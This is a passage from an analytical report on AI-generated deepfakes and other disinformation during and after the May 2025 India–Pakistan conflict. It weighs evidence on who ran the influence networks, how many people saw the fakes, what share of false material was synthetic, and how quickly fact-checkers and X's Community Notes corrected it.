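BOOM started from fakes that hurt India, so it was likely to find Pakistani accounts. Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company that sells threat intelligence, looked at both sides in *Influence Operations and Conflict Escalation in South Asia*. It found two networks of inauthentic accounts that had been active for years before the May 2025 crisis. The pro-Indian network, which it named Hidden Charkha, had more than 900 accounts, and the pro-Pakistani network, Khyber Defender, had more than 300.

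Hidden Charkha and Khyber Defender worked in much the same way. They pushed hashtags into the trending lists, imitated news outlets and posted AI-generated pictures. Hidden Charkha also used generated faces as profile photographs, sometimes with a veil or another object across the face to avoid detection. Khyber Defender circulated forged Indian military documents, but Recorded Future thinks the forgeries probably began with a separate anonymous account. The people who spread a fake are therefore not necessarily the ones who made it.

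The evidence about who runs Khyber Defender is fairly strong. Recorded Future attributes the network's content with high confidence to Team 64, a company and activist collective in north-western Pakistan. The network's graphics carried Team 64's logo, and some accounts said they were posting on its behalf. After the ceasefire, the accounts circulated a graphic calling Team 64 the "digital defenders of Pakistan".

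Recorded Future could not name an organisation behind Hidden Charkha. It inferred that the operators were in India partly from their posting times, which followed a nine-to-five day in Indian time with a pause for lunch. Pakistan's clock is only half an hour behind India's, so the schedule is weak evidence of which country they were in, and the opinions they posted are a better guide. Recorded Future believes that patriotism very likely motivated both networks, but the schedule suggests that Hidden Charkha's operators were doing a job, since volunteers would surely post in the evenings too.

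Recorded Future judged both networks "almost certainly aligned" with their governments' aims, but could not establish that either government supervised them. Khyber Defender's accounts supported Imran Khan while he was prime minister and turned against him after he lost office in April 2022. That is consistent with people who support whoever holds power in Islamabad, whether or not they take instructions.

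EU DisinfoLab's *Indian Chronicles* (2020) described a pro-Indian campaign that had run since 2005 under the Srivastava Group, a business network in Delhi. The Brussels-based researchers found more than 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries, and over ten organisations accredited to the UN Human Rights Council, most of them defunct groups that the operators had revived. The operators also used the name of a former president of the European Parliament and listed Louis Sohn, a law professor who had died in 2006.

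The evidence for that attribution is stronger than any yet published about the X cluster. Ankit Srivastava, who led the group, had used his personal or company email addresses to buy more than 400 of the campaign's domain names, according to Global Voices' *European NGO uncovers a 15-year Indian disinformation campaign* (2020). These records connect him to the websites but do not show that the Indian government ordered the work. ANI, an Indian news agency, spread the network's material, and in 2023 EU DisinfoLab reported that ANI had also quoted sources that did not exist. The operators of 2005 to 2020 worked before convincing generative AI and stole the names of real people and organisations, whereas Hidden Charkha could generate faces for people who had never existed.

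Some Indian influencers openly endorsed spreading falsehoods, imitating the Jaipur Dialogues' advice to amplify damaging news about Pakistan, "true or false". Article 14's *In India-Pakistan Conflict, The Right Wing Owns, Justifies, Tells Everyone To Spread* quotes an account with close to 300,000 followers that listed invented events, such as a coup in Pakistan, and called the people who shared them the "electronic warfare arm of the motherland". A retired Indian major cited Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda chief, while arguing for a new front against Pakistan. Pratik Sinha, co-founder of Alt News, said it was the first time he had seen Indians publicly describe spreading falsehoods as information warfare.

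These posts show that their writers were willing to spread false claims, but not that they made any deepfakes. The claims they were defending were mostly ordinary false reports of Indian victories. Sinha suspected that some of them were embarrassed and were using the language of warfare to cover their mistakes. In Newslaundry's *Is posting fake news really part of 'information warfare'* (2025), Nandakishore Harikumar, the founder of a cybersecurity firm, said that real information warfare needed coordination and that this was "more of engagement farming".

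Both governments benefited from the volunteers without having to direct them. Article 14 reports that Indian officials energetically debunked false stories of attacks inside India but left alone false claims that Indian forces had reached Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad. In Pakistan, the authorities lifted a long ban on X in May 2025 and praised users for countering Indian propaganda, according to Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation. A government that tolerates or praises volunteers can get much of what a troll farm would provide without giving orders that investigators could find.

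### The alleged Chinese campaign against the Rafale

China is Pakistan's main arms supplier, and its J-10 fighters fought India's French-made Rafales in May 2025. In November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, accused China of running a disinformation campaign to hurt Rafale sales and promote another Chinese fighter, the J-35. According to the passage quoted by ThePrint, China used fake social media accounts to spread "AI and video game images of supposed 'debris'" from planes that its weapons destroyed. The commission cited French intelligence as its source.

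Scroll's *US government takes note of 'Chinese disinformation campaign' against Rafale* noted that the commission was relying on a July 2025 Associated Press article, which ran in The Independent as *France says China used embassies to undermine sales of French fighter jet*. The article contained two separate allegations. A French intelligence service said that Chinese defence attachés had disparaged the Rafale in meetings with officials of other countries, which had then told France. French officials also described an online campaign that included AI-generated content, and French researchers had counted more than 1,000 new accounts promoting Chinese technology, but the officials said they had been unable to link the online campaign directly to the Chinese government. The commission merged the two allegations and so attributed the AI images to Beijing, which the French had not done.

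The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) removes the original report's references to AI images, fake accounts and French intelligence, and replaces the J-35 with the J-10. It still says that China "actively participated in a disinformation campaign", but now describes the material as mislabelled photographs and video game clips. The original report also said that Chinese diplomats persuaded Indonesia to halt a Rafale purchase. The corrected version says that they reportedly tried and failed.

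The added citations are press articles and two posts by Chinese state media. In one of the posts, on 7 May, *China Daily* reported that at least three Indian jets had crashed in Kashmir, citing the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*. India's government called the claim propaganda. But France's air force chief, General Jérôme Bellanger, has said he saw evidence of three Indian losses, including a Rafale, so the post's figure may well be right. The post is good evidence that a state newspaper publicised Indian losses, but it does little to show a covert campaign.

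China's defence ministry dismissed the French allegations as "groundless rumors and slander". The foreign ministry called the American report false and the commission biased, according to Arab News' *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict* (2025). The claim about the embassies is plausible, since China had jets to sell, but it rests on unpublished findings from an unnamed French intelligence service, seen by the Associated Press. Nobody has publicly identified the makers of the AI images of wrecked Rafales. News stories from November 2025 with the original wording are still online, and anyone who reads them without the correction will think a US government body traced the images to Beijing.

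### After the ceasefire

Recorded Future found that Hidden Charkha posted far more after the ceasefire announcement, while Khyber Defender kept posting at its wartime rate. Each network accused the other country of breaking the truce. The networks and the makers of deepfakes had little reason to stop, because the two governments were still arguing about how many aircraft each had lost.

On 10 August 2025 General Dwivedi gave a speech about preparing for the next war. The next day a propaganda account on X posted part of it with an added passage in which he seemed to admit that India had lost six jets and 250 soldiers. The forger had altered only about five seconds. At 20 seconds the general's lips stopped matching his words and he began to speak faster, and by 26 seconds the genuine footage had resumed. Dawn reported that the clip drew 140,700 views and that Jan Achakzai, a former provincial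 minister in Pakistan, was among those who shared it. The fact-checking project iVerify, also in Pakistan, corrected the claim after finding the original speech and comparing the two.

An earlier fake of Dwivedi, which India's government debunked in July, also used the figure of 250 dead soldiers. Such repetition can make an invented number familiar even to people who never believed the first clip.

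Fakes also accompanied the fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2025 and 2026, but few details are on record. Khan and colleagues describe recycled videos and fabricated footage of attacks by both sides, but don't identify any clip or account. BOOM says that the X cluster also targeted the Afghan Taliban. *India-linked disinformation network targeting Pakistan exposed* (2026), a story from the Pakistani broadcaster HUM News, cited unnamed analysts in alleging that dozens of accounts run from India and Afghanistan were posing as Iranians to turn opinion against Pakistan. The allegation resembles BOOM's finding with the countries reversed. It may be true, but it needs evidence as specific as BOOM's.

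By July 2026 India had a new army chief, and he too had appeared in a fake, which showed him accusing the government of hiding deaths from Operation Sindoor. Deshpande wrote in *Operation Fake News* that most such fakes "are traced to Pakistan", but did not say who had traced them or how.

That month Indian intelligence agencies warned of a deepfake campaign against the army. Protests were spreading over a leaked medical entrance examination, and officials had found nearly 20 videos in which people in uniform criticised the government. According to officials cited in IANS' *Intelligence Agencies Warn of Deepfake Campaign Targeting Army Amid CJP Protests* (2026), people posted the videos, shared them widely for a few hours and then deleted them to make the source harder to trace. The officials did not rule out foreign involvement, and said that accounts backed by Pakistan's intelligence service,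 the ISI, had run similar propaganda during Operation Sindoor.

None of the officials gave a name, and IANS reported no forensic results. The people in the videos wore no name tags or insignia, so investigators could not identify them. A forger might leave out insignia because AI models tend to distort them, but a real soldier who wanted to complain without being punished would also remove them, and might delete the video a few hours later. There is no evidence that the videos are genuine, but a government facing protests benefits from calling such videos foreign fakes, so its claim alone is not enough to establish that they are.

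The latest cases followed an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir on 11 November 2026, when gunmen on motorcycles wounded three paramilitary police at a checkpoint in Kulgam. By the next afternoon, a video was circulating that seemed to show a defence analyst, Praful Bakshi, calling the attack a false-flag operation to distract the public from opposition protests. Anika K (2026), in *Defence Expert Praful Bakshi Didn't Call Kulgam Attack a 'False Flag Operation'*, traced the footage to an interview Bakshi gave ANI on the day of the attack, in which he said that Indian intelligence had "slipped up" and that the forces should go on the offensive. One detection tool put the chance that the speech was AI-generated at 99.1 per cent. The same week, The Quint's *WebQoof Recap* (2026) covered a deepfake that seemed to show the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, saying that army morale was low.

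Nobody has shown who made either video. In 2025, Pakistani accounts called the Pahalgam attack a false flag within hours, and the X cluster made the same claim about an explosion near Delhi's Red Fort that November. The Bakshi fake fits this established Pakistani theme, but it also suited anyone in India who wanted to embarrass Modi's government.

The Dwivedi and Bakshi fakes both used footage about a day old. Raina said that Indian commanders avoided the spotlight before Operation Sindoor but now speak in public much more often, and that whenever one of them made a statement, her team knew somebody would manipulate it. Each appearance meant to reassure the public also gave forgers fresh footage and a current topic. That helps to explain why the fakes did not depend on fighting, since forgers could use an air crash, a bombing, an election or a protest just as well.

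The evidence about who was responsible varies a good deal from case to case:

| Case | Shown by published evidence | Asserted by officials | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X cluster, 2025 | The same accounts recur; X placed several in Pakistan | – | Who runs them |
| Khyber Defender | Ties to Team 64 | – | Any state direction |
| Hidden Charkha | Inauthentic accounts promoting India | – | Who runs it |
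| Srivastava network, 2005–2020 | Srivastava bought the domains | – | Any state direction |
| Campaign against the Rafale | Chinese state media publicised Indian losses | Chinese attachés disparaged the jet (France) | Who made the AI images |
| Army videos, July 2026 | – | Foreign, possibly ISI, involvement (India) | Whether they are fake, and who made them |
| Kulgam deepfakes, 2026 | The Bakshi clip altered an ANI interview | – | Who made them |

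Almost all the documented deepfakes since the ceasefire attack India. This may partly be because India has many fact-checkers, and BOOM built its investigation from their debunks. Nobody has published a similar study of synthetic media aimed at Pakistan since May 2025. Hidden Charkha had three times as many accounts as its Pakistani counterpart and became busier after the ceasefire, so the small number of documented deepfakes attacking Pakistan does not show that the Indian side stopped.

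## How many people saw the fakes, and how much of the false material was synthetic?

One post of an AI-generated picture showing Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins drew 9.6 million views on X during the May 2025 crisis. The most popular copy of the forged admission by General Chaudhry, Pakistan's military spokesman, drew 824,800. How well such numbers represent the whole crisis depends on how researchers found the posts.

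### Views on X

ISD tracked false claims only on X, from 6 to 11 May 2025. Its analysts chose the claims by hand, using news reports, government statements and Community Notes. They then searched for copies with Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring tool, and picked out the posts with the most engagement. The results therefore don't measure how much engagement a typical false post got, or what share of all posts about the fighting were false.

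Khan and colleagues at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) gathered 1,200 posts from several platforms. They searched with keywords taken from the work of fact-checkers such as BOOM, Alt News and AFP, along with Hindi and Urdu versions, so the collection was less likely to include falsehoods that no fact-checker had noticed. They then sorted the posts by type. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 came from verified accounts, whose posts X's algorithm promotes.

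The table lists the most-viewed false posts in the two studies. The figures for Karachi port, the Philadelphia crash, the Pakistani government, Chaudhry and Trump come from ISD, and the rest come from CSOH.

| What the post showed or claimed | Material | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi stadium in ruins | AI image | 9.6 million |
| A plane crash in Philadelphia, presented as an attack on Karachi port | Recycled footage | 2.9 million |
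| A Pakistani government montage promising a "befitting reply" | Included a video game clip | 2.4 million |
| Pakistani jets shot down over Bhuj, in India | Flight simulator | 2.2 million |
| Karachi port "in ashes" | Written claim | 2 million |
| Indian forces destroying Pakistani drones | Video game | 1.6 million |
| An Indian jet shooting down a JF-17 | Video game | 1.3 million |
| A drone hitting Rawalpindi stadium | AI image | 1 million |
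| Chaudhry admitting the loss of two jets | Deepfake | 824,800 |
| Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | Deepfake | 793,300 |
| Bombing in Gaza, presented as Indian strikes | Recycled footage | 727,000 |

Five smaller posts, with 210,000 to 611,300 views each, bring the total to sixteen. One is the second most viewed copy of the Chaudhry clip, with 365,000 views. The other four use old pictures of aircraft or a stock photograph of a warship.

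Five of the sixteen posts were synthetic, and they drew about 12.6 million of the 27.3 million views, or 46 per cent. Without the stadium post, which had 9.6 million views, the synthetic share falls to 17 per cent. Because one picture changes the share this much, it can't be used to estimate how much synthetic material people saw. The view counts suggest that a few posts drew most of the views, and that deepfakes of officials were not especially likely to be among them. A flight simulator clip had more views than both Chaudhry posts and the Trump post combined.

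The second stadium picture came from an account named after the player auction of the Indian Premier League, India's main cricket competition. Pictures of a famous cricket ground may have reached people who did not follow military news, though neither study tested this.

### The Karachi port story

At about 11 pm Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account falsely claimed on X that the "entire port [of Karachi] is in ashes". The post received 2 million views and 60,000 likes over the next four days. Pakistan's military had reported shooting down 25 Indian drones that day, so a further attack was easy to believe.

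Other users posted images to illustrate the claim. Video of a January 2025 crash in Philadelphia drew more views than the claim itself, and a stock photograph of the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant firing a missile drew another 511,800 views.

At least ten Indian news channels reported the attack based on these posts, according to ISD. Khan and colleagues found that outlets including ABP News and Live Hindustan had used an image of a 2023 naval drill, and that Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government, had also posted it. On 9 May the port's X account announced that the port had "sustained heavy damage following a strike by India". The port says hackers had taken over the account.

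The Karachi story got news coverage, a minister's endorsement and an apparent confirmation from the victim without any help from generative AI. Its audience was also much larger than its view counts, which leave out everyone who heard the story on television. The same is true of the Chaudhry clip, which RNZ (2025) says thousands of Indian accounts shared before it reached television debates.

### What X leaves out

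X is a poor guide to what Pakistanis saw, because Pakistan lifted its long ban on the site only during the crisis and much Pakistani AI video circulated on TikTok. Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation studied TikTok, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Bluesky as well as X, and found TikTok often had more harmful material than X.

The foundation's collection of about 1,100 posts, 275 of them from X, includes hate speech and sexual abuse as well as false claims and AI-generated videos, so it is not a count of fakes. The researchers gathered material until December 2025. Most of the posts came from Indian accounts, but CSOH supplied the Indian data, so the two studies overlap and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

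The study states that it does not try to establish how prevalent disinformation was or to measure its direct effect on public opinion. Its YouTube figures show why that caution is sensible. One business coach accounts for 48.5 million of the 48.9 million views in a list of the most popular channels in the collection, while most of the large news broadcasters have tens of thousands. Any average or total from the list would therefore mostly reflect his channel.

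### Thirteen fact-checks in a hundred

Fact-checkers' archives come closer to showing what share of the false material was synthetic, because the total number of fact-checks in each archive is known. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) covers the 101 fact-checks that the Indian outlet published in English, Hindi and Bangla in May 2025. Thirteen of them (13 per cent) involved AI, which BOOM categorised as seven videos, three images and three deepfakes. About 65 (64.4 per cent) featured old or unrelated material.

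Both percentages cover all 101 of the month's fact-checks, but only 69 of those concerned the conflict. AI items made up at most 19 per cent of the 69, which would be the share if all 13 concerned the conflict. Old or unrelated material made up at least 48 per cent, because even if all 32 fact-checks on other subjects involved such material, 33 about the conflict would remain. Old or unrelated material therefore outnumbered AI items by at least five to two in BOOM's conflict fact-checks.

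Some of the old material came from prominent sources. The BJP shared a montage of supposed Indian strikes that in fact showed Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase. Another video supposedly showed damage at Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase, but BOOM traced it to Khartoum airport, partly because one of the aircraft had "Sudan" written on its tail. Several news outlets also repeated a warning that a Pakistani cyberattack would shut India's cash machines, a hoax that has resurfaced repeatedly since 2017.

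### Why fact-checks are not a sample

Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading, look harmful and can be checked. During the fighting there were far too many to check. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* quotes the fact-checker Uzair Rizvi: "A month's worth of misinformation bombarded social media within a few hours." BOOM's count of 69 conflict fact-checks therefore reflects its staff's capacity as well as the amount of false material.

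BOOM's total also counts each fact-check once, however many people saw the claim. A debunked picture with ten million views would count the same as a little-seen forged notice cancelling university exams.

The method may also understate or overstate the share of AI fakes, and it is hard to know which. A recycled clip often takes minutes to expose, because a reverse image search can turn up the original. A cloned voice in an invented phone call has no original to find, so a newsroom may never reach a verdict on it, and the archive would then understate AI's share. But editors may give a deepfake of a general priority over another mislabelled explosion because it makes a better story, and that would overstate it.

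In 2025, Alt News checked 39 AI-generated videos or images, while BOOM published 219 AI-related fact-checks. The two Indian outlets faced the same amount of synthetic media, so the difference must come from the size of their newsrooms, what they chose to check and how they counted.

The gap was wider still in Bangladesh. Digi Bangla Tech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* reports that the Election Commission said it had identified 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation by 2 February 2026, using a monitoring platform from the United Nations Development Programme. That is more than 570 times the 150 AI items confirmed by 20 February by the nine fact-checking organisations whose work Raso pooled. Neither figure is much use without knowing what was counted. A monitoring platform may log every copy of a video, whereas fact-checkers count each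 claim once, and software may also label as false or AI-made a lot of material that a person would not.

### What arrived on Indian phones

A better sample would come from the messages people received. WhatsApp has more than 600 million users in India but encrypts messages end to end, so researchers can study private groups only if members share their messages.

Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* drew on content from the phones of about 400 people in three villages in northern and central India. The phones held more than a million pieces of content from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups. Garimella concentrated on the 2,000 or so items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. A manual check of each item found fewer than a dozen made with generative AI, or under 0.6 per cent. These included pictures of a futuristic railway station passed off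 as the new one at Ayodhya, a Hindu pilgrimage city, and a video of a muscular monk abusing Muslims.

This study is often relevant to arguments about the 2024 general election, but its data end more than five months before voting began. The volunteers were also not a representative sample. Garimella argues that anything spreading very widely would probably have reached at least one of them. That is reasonable for pictures and videos but less reassuring for audio, because a person checking messages by ear could easily miss a good voice clone. The study found no AI-written text either, but Garimella concedes that it may have been impossible to recognise.

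He attributes the low number to the fact that making content was never the main difficulty. The BJP already had large teams producing political messages and a network of WhatsApp groups to distribute them, so cheaper production helped it little. A new party with no such network might gain more, though it would still need people to forward its material.

False pictures were common on WhatsApp before generative AI. Up to 13 per cent of the images in large public groups during the 2019 general election were false or misleading, according to an estimate by Garimella and Eckles cited in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025). Public groups may contain more political material than private ones, so the figure does not describe WhatsApp as a whole.

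Evidence from the 2024 campaign supports the same conclusion. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had helped set up a helpline where users could send suspicious clips to Pamposh Raina's team of deepfake analysts. Raina said in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that simple editing accounted for most of what people sent in. Because the helpline was meant to catch AI-generated material, users presumably sent clips they suspected of being AI-generated. The fact that most were not is fairly strong evidence that ordinary editing was more common than AI generation.

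*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, by Nemani and Garimella, describes a much larger collection of 5.5 million messages from April to September 2024, donated by 3,127 people in 100 places across Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Only about 1 per cent carried the "forwarded many times" tag, and about a tenth of the groups were explicitly political. A person could therefore receive political falsehoods mainly from relatives, neighbours or a village council group, where no outside fact-checker would see them.

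Their work also revealed a problem that a better sample would not fix. At least three local people labelled each message, judging questions such as whether it was misleading. Agreement between them mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If trained local readers disagree this much about what is misleading, any estimate of the synthetic share of "false material" depends partly on who decides what is false.

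### How the share has grown

BOOM's fact-check counts are the closest thing to a trend, since a single newsroom produced the whole series. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) lists 97 AI-related fact-checks in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The number doubled in 2025 even though BOOM's report on 2024 was headlined *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Misinformation Peaked In 2024* (2025).

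The AI share of all BOOM's fact-checks rose even faster, from 8.35 per cent in 2024 to 20.5 per cent in 2025, partly because BOOM published fewer fact-checks. The total fell from about 1,290 in 2024 to 1,067 in 2025. The 2024 total is inferred from the 108 AI items that made up 8.35 per cent of it. At the 2024 volume, the 219 AI items in 2025 would have been 17 per cent, still twice the 2024 share.

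Many of these items had little to do with politics. In 2024, investment and health scams were among the main AI subjects, along with election claims. In 2025, BOOM classed 78 of the 219 as "AI slop", low-quality synthetic filler made to attract clicks, such as a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival and a video of a 120-foot snake. Another 45 were part of the deepfake campaign against prominent Indians that followed Operation Sindoor, and 22 of those targeted military leaders.

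The share of fact-checks involving AI was unusually low in May 2025, the month of the fighting. It was 13 per cent (13 of 101), compared with 21 per cent (206 of 966) in the other eleven months of the year. Recycled footage needs no preparation, and years of war in Gaza and Ukraine had produced plenty of it.

The synthetic share seems to have risen in elections too. AI featured in just under 5 per cent of BOOM's election fact-checks during the 2024 general election. Deepfakes of political leaders alone accounted for nine of the 77 fact-checks, or 12 per cent, that BOOM published on Bihar's state election in November 2025. With only nine cases, a few more or fewer would change that percentage a good deal.

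| Fact-checks counted | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| India, all subjects, 2024 | 8% | Chowdhury |
| India, all subjects, May 2025 | 13% | BOOM |
| India, all subjects, 2025 | 21% | Chowdhury |
| Bangladesh, political claims, December 2025 to February 2026 | 13% | Raso |

The synthetic share of false material has changed less in Bangladesh. Fact-checkers there found that about one item in ten involved AI in 2025, according to Asia News Network's *Misinformation in Bangladesh rose by 30 percent in 2025* (2026), and the figure for the election period was only slightly higher. But Das's *From election to Iran war* counts 1,805 separate false claims in the first three months of 2026, up 40 per cent on the previous quarter. The number of synthetic fakes can therefore grow while their share barely changes.

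The largest recorded share of synthetic material comes from the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that nearly 50 per cent of the claims its Indian fact-checkers examined in the first 26 days carried AI-generated visuals. Staff who had covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza noticed fewer old clips than before. Some deepfakes showed Modi and his ministers backing Israel, and accounts based in Pakistan shared several of them.

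The Quint does not say how many claims its percentage is based on, and its staff chose which to check, as BOOM's do. Older methods also remained in use. ThePrint's *Disinfo is rewriting Iran conflict in real time* (2026) describes a viral video of a burning warship that was genuine footage with an invented caption. Still, a rise from 13 per cent to nearly 50 in ten months is too large to be explained entirely by differences between two newsrooms. Video generators had become cheaper and better, and anyone inventing scenes from a new India–Pakistan conflict would have the newer tools, so the May 2025 figure is probably a poor guide to the next crisis.

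### From views to belief

X counts a view each time a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, so one person can add several views to the same post. The total also includes journalists, fact-checkers and people mocking the post. The stadium picture's 9.6 million views therefore came from a smaller, unknown number of people, and an unknown share of them lived in India or Pakistan.

Likes indicate approval a little better than views do. The Karachi port post drew one like for every 33 views, the fake Trump post one for every 61 and the main stadium picture one for every 74, but the leading Chaudhry post drew only one for every 634. That clip is long and mixes English with Urdu, so many viewers may have scrolled on before the general admitted anything. Even a like is not evidence of belief, since anyone following the Jaipur Dialogues' advice to amplify damaging news, "true or false", could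 like a post without believing it.

A few accounts describe how false reports affected people. South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, reported that a student in New Delhi panicked on 7 May when television channels reported a Pakistani strike on her home town in Kashmir, and that footage of the supposed attack on Karachi port frightened people in Karachi and Peshawar. Pratik Sinha of Alt News told Article 14 that Indians believed the Karachi story because all their sources repeated it and nobody in authority objected. None of these cases involved synthetic media, and the accounts don't show how many people reacted the same way.

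Some false beliefs predated the fakes. A nationally representative telephone survey of Pakistanis by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2022) found widespread misperceptions about the strength of Pakistan's own military. Many respondents also disbelieved things that were true, and people who knew more about politics were more likely to accept some of the falsehoods. A Pakistani who enjoyed an AI video of a Pakistani victory in 2025 may have already believed for years in the military strength it portrayed, so the video may not have changed their views.

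Telling those two possibilities apart requires an experiment. Researchers at LUMS, a university in Lahore, ran one with Pakistanis who had little experience of digital media. They played audio deepfakes of true and false news stories, randomly varied the content and the public figure whose voice was used, and asked how accurate each story seemed. Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of a familiar voice from that of a plausible story, which view counts cannot do. They also tested a lesson meant to help people recognise such recordings.

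People who judge a story accurate may not act on it. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (2025) comes closer to measuring action, with simultaneous face-to-face experiments in Pakistan's Punjab province and in Uttar Pradesh that tested whether correcting a rumour makes people less willing to support mob violence against religious minorities. The experiments measured attitudes expressed to an interviewer, and they tested corrections, not deepfakes.

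Even for ordinary election falsehoods, it is unclear how well misinformation sponsored by politicians shifts voters' beliefs and preferences (Daxecker and Prasad, 2025, *Preaching to the converted*). Wartime fakes are harder to study because survey respondents judge recordings in calm conditions, at a researcher's request. Someone who hears a recording while air-defence guns are firing has more reason to be afraid and less time to check it, and an experimenter could not ethically recreate those conditions.

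## How long did the fakes stand before they were corrected?

People who saw the forged clip of General Chaudhry, Pakistan's military spokesman, on 8 May 2025 could have found a correction the same day by searching, but the posts gave most of them no reason to search. How long a fake stood can be measured from its first post to the first public correction anywhere, to a label on the post itself, or to when the correction reaches the people who saw the fake. The debunking lag is either of the first two measures, which can differ by days. The third matters most for what people believe, but nobody seems to have measured it for the May 2025 crisis.

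### The Chaudhry clip

The clip was spreading on 8 May, though nobody has established the hour of the first post. OSINTWarfare, an X account that posts open-source intelligence, warned that day that AI appeared to have altered the video. The Express Tribune quoted the warning when it debunked the clip, so the first correction took less than a day. The newspaper's debunk was rather weak, because it had little technical evidence beyond a jump in the audio and misidentified the footage.

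Fuller proof came on 9 May, when BOOM published Chatterjee's fact-check at 1:15 pm Indian time and NewsMeter published Alam's at 5 pm. If the first post went up on 8 May, BOOM took between 13 and 37 hours to publish. In that time its staff found the original press conference, obtained Hany Farid's analysis by email and ran the audio through a second detection tool. The ceasefire took effect about 28 hours after BOOM's fact-check appeared.

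None of this appeared under the posts that spread the clip most widely. ISD found no user-written Community Note on either of the two most-viewed copies it identified, both posted by verified accounts. X's policy bans synthetic media that may cause "widespread confusion on public issues". In the case of another fake, which showed Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan", every identical copy that ISD found carried a "manipulated media" tag, however small its audience. X could evidently tag all the copies of a fake once it had recognised one, and ISD calls X's treatment of the two fakes inconsistent.

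Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation reported in 2026 that every X post they had logged from April and May 2025 was still online. Facebook and Instagram had by then removed a large part of the content logged there. It is unclear how much TikTok removed, because the researchers write in one place that most of the videos are gone and in another that most of the misogynistic ones remain. Posts by established Indian news channels stayed up on Facebook and YouTube, while private users' posts were more likely to disappear after a complaint.

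The newspapers and the television channel that had repeated Chaudhry's "admission" eventually deleted or rewrote their stories. Alt News found that the web address of the *Times of India* story still contained the original headline, and that the *Statesman* address now led to the paper's home page. Alt News mentions no published correction or apology by any of the outlets. A reader who had closed the page on 8 May would not learn from a silent deletion that the story was false.

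WhatsApp users had to ask fact-checkers about the clip. Some sent it to BOOM's tipline, and one sent it to Soch Fact Check in Pakistan. Pratik Sinha of Alt News told the Reuters Institute that his site's fact-checks "also trickled into WhatsApp" and that YouTubers began quoting them. This suggests that corrections spread through the same channels as the fakes, but it doesn't show how many people they reached.

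### How quickly notes appeared on X

ISD recorded when notes appeared on some of the most-viewed false posts of the crisis. "None" in the table means ISD had found no note when it published in June 2025.

| False post | Time until a Community Note |
|---|---|
| Old photograph of a crashed Indian MiG-29, presented as a newly lost Rafale | Within 10 minutes |
| Plane crash in Philadelphia, presented as an attack on Karachi port | Within 40 minutes |
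| Deepfake of Trump threatening Pakistan | Under 24 hours |
| Pakistani government montage with a video game clip | More than 20 hours |
| Another old photograph of a crashed Indian jet | None |
| Stock photograph of an Indian aircraft carrier, presented as an attack on Karachi | None |
| Written claim that Karachi port was "in ashes" | None |
| Deepfake of Chaudhry, two most-viewed copies | None |

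ISD chose these posts by hand, so the lags show a range but not an average. The two fastest notes were on old footage, which a reverse image search can expose in minutes. But an equally old photograph of another jet got no note, and three posts about the same made-up attack on Karachi had different outcomes.

Fast notes did not always work either. About half an hour after a note appeared under the MiG-29 photograph, the Pakistani journalist who had posted the photograph said it was only "illustrative". By 27 May the note had disappeared without explanation. The Philadelphia video became one of the most-viewed false posts of the crisis despite its early note, though X's view counter does not show how many people saw the post before the note appeared.

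In a broader count, Khan and colleagues at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) examined 437 misleading X posts and found that 73, about 17 per cent, had a Community Note. The centre's director, Raqib Hameed Naik, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that X's system "failed miserably". He may be right, but without a comparable figure from a calmer month or another war, 17 per cent does not show that X did worse than usual in this crisis. The figure also depends on the day the researchers looked, since notes can arrive late or vanish.

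### Why most posts had no note

*X's Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) describes two tests that a note must pass before it becomes public. Enough raters must find it helpful, and the centre puts the threshold at 40 per cent. Those raters must also include people who usually disagree about other notes. This second requirement, known as bridging, stops one political camp from publishing notes simply by outnumbering the other, but it also means that a correct note can wait indefinitely if only one camp rates it. X withdraws a published note if its scores later fall, which may have happened to the one under the MiG-29.

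That kind of agreement is rare during a war. An Indian user who enjoyed seeing a Pakistani general appear to admit defeat had little reason to approve a note correcting the fake, and approval from Pakistanis alone would probably not have been enough.

Few people write or rate notes in the region's languages. Only 1,737 of the 1.85 million public notes the centre analysed were in South Asian languages. By its count, fewer than 40 per cent of drafts in those languages pass both tests, compared with about 65 per cent in English. Activity in Hindi, Urdu and the other languages rises ten- to twentyfold around elections and falls back within weeks, so few practised contributors are active when a war starts between elections.

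Language cannot explain everything, though, because many of the most-viewed posts were in English, as was most of Chaudhry's forged speech. Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation want platforms to invest in detection tools that work in more languages. Such tools might have helped with other fakes, but existing tools mostly worked on the Chaudhry clip. Five of the seven audio classifiers that analysts ran for NewsMeter classified the voice as synthetic with high confidence. The other two did not, and a volunteer without access to a specialist would have had to decide which results to trust.

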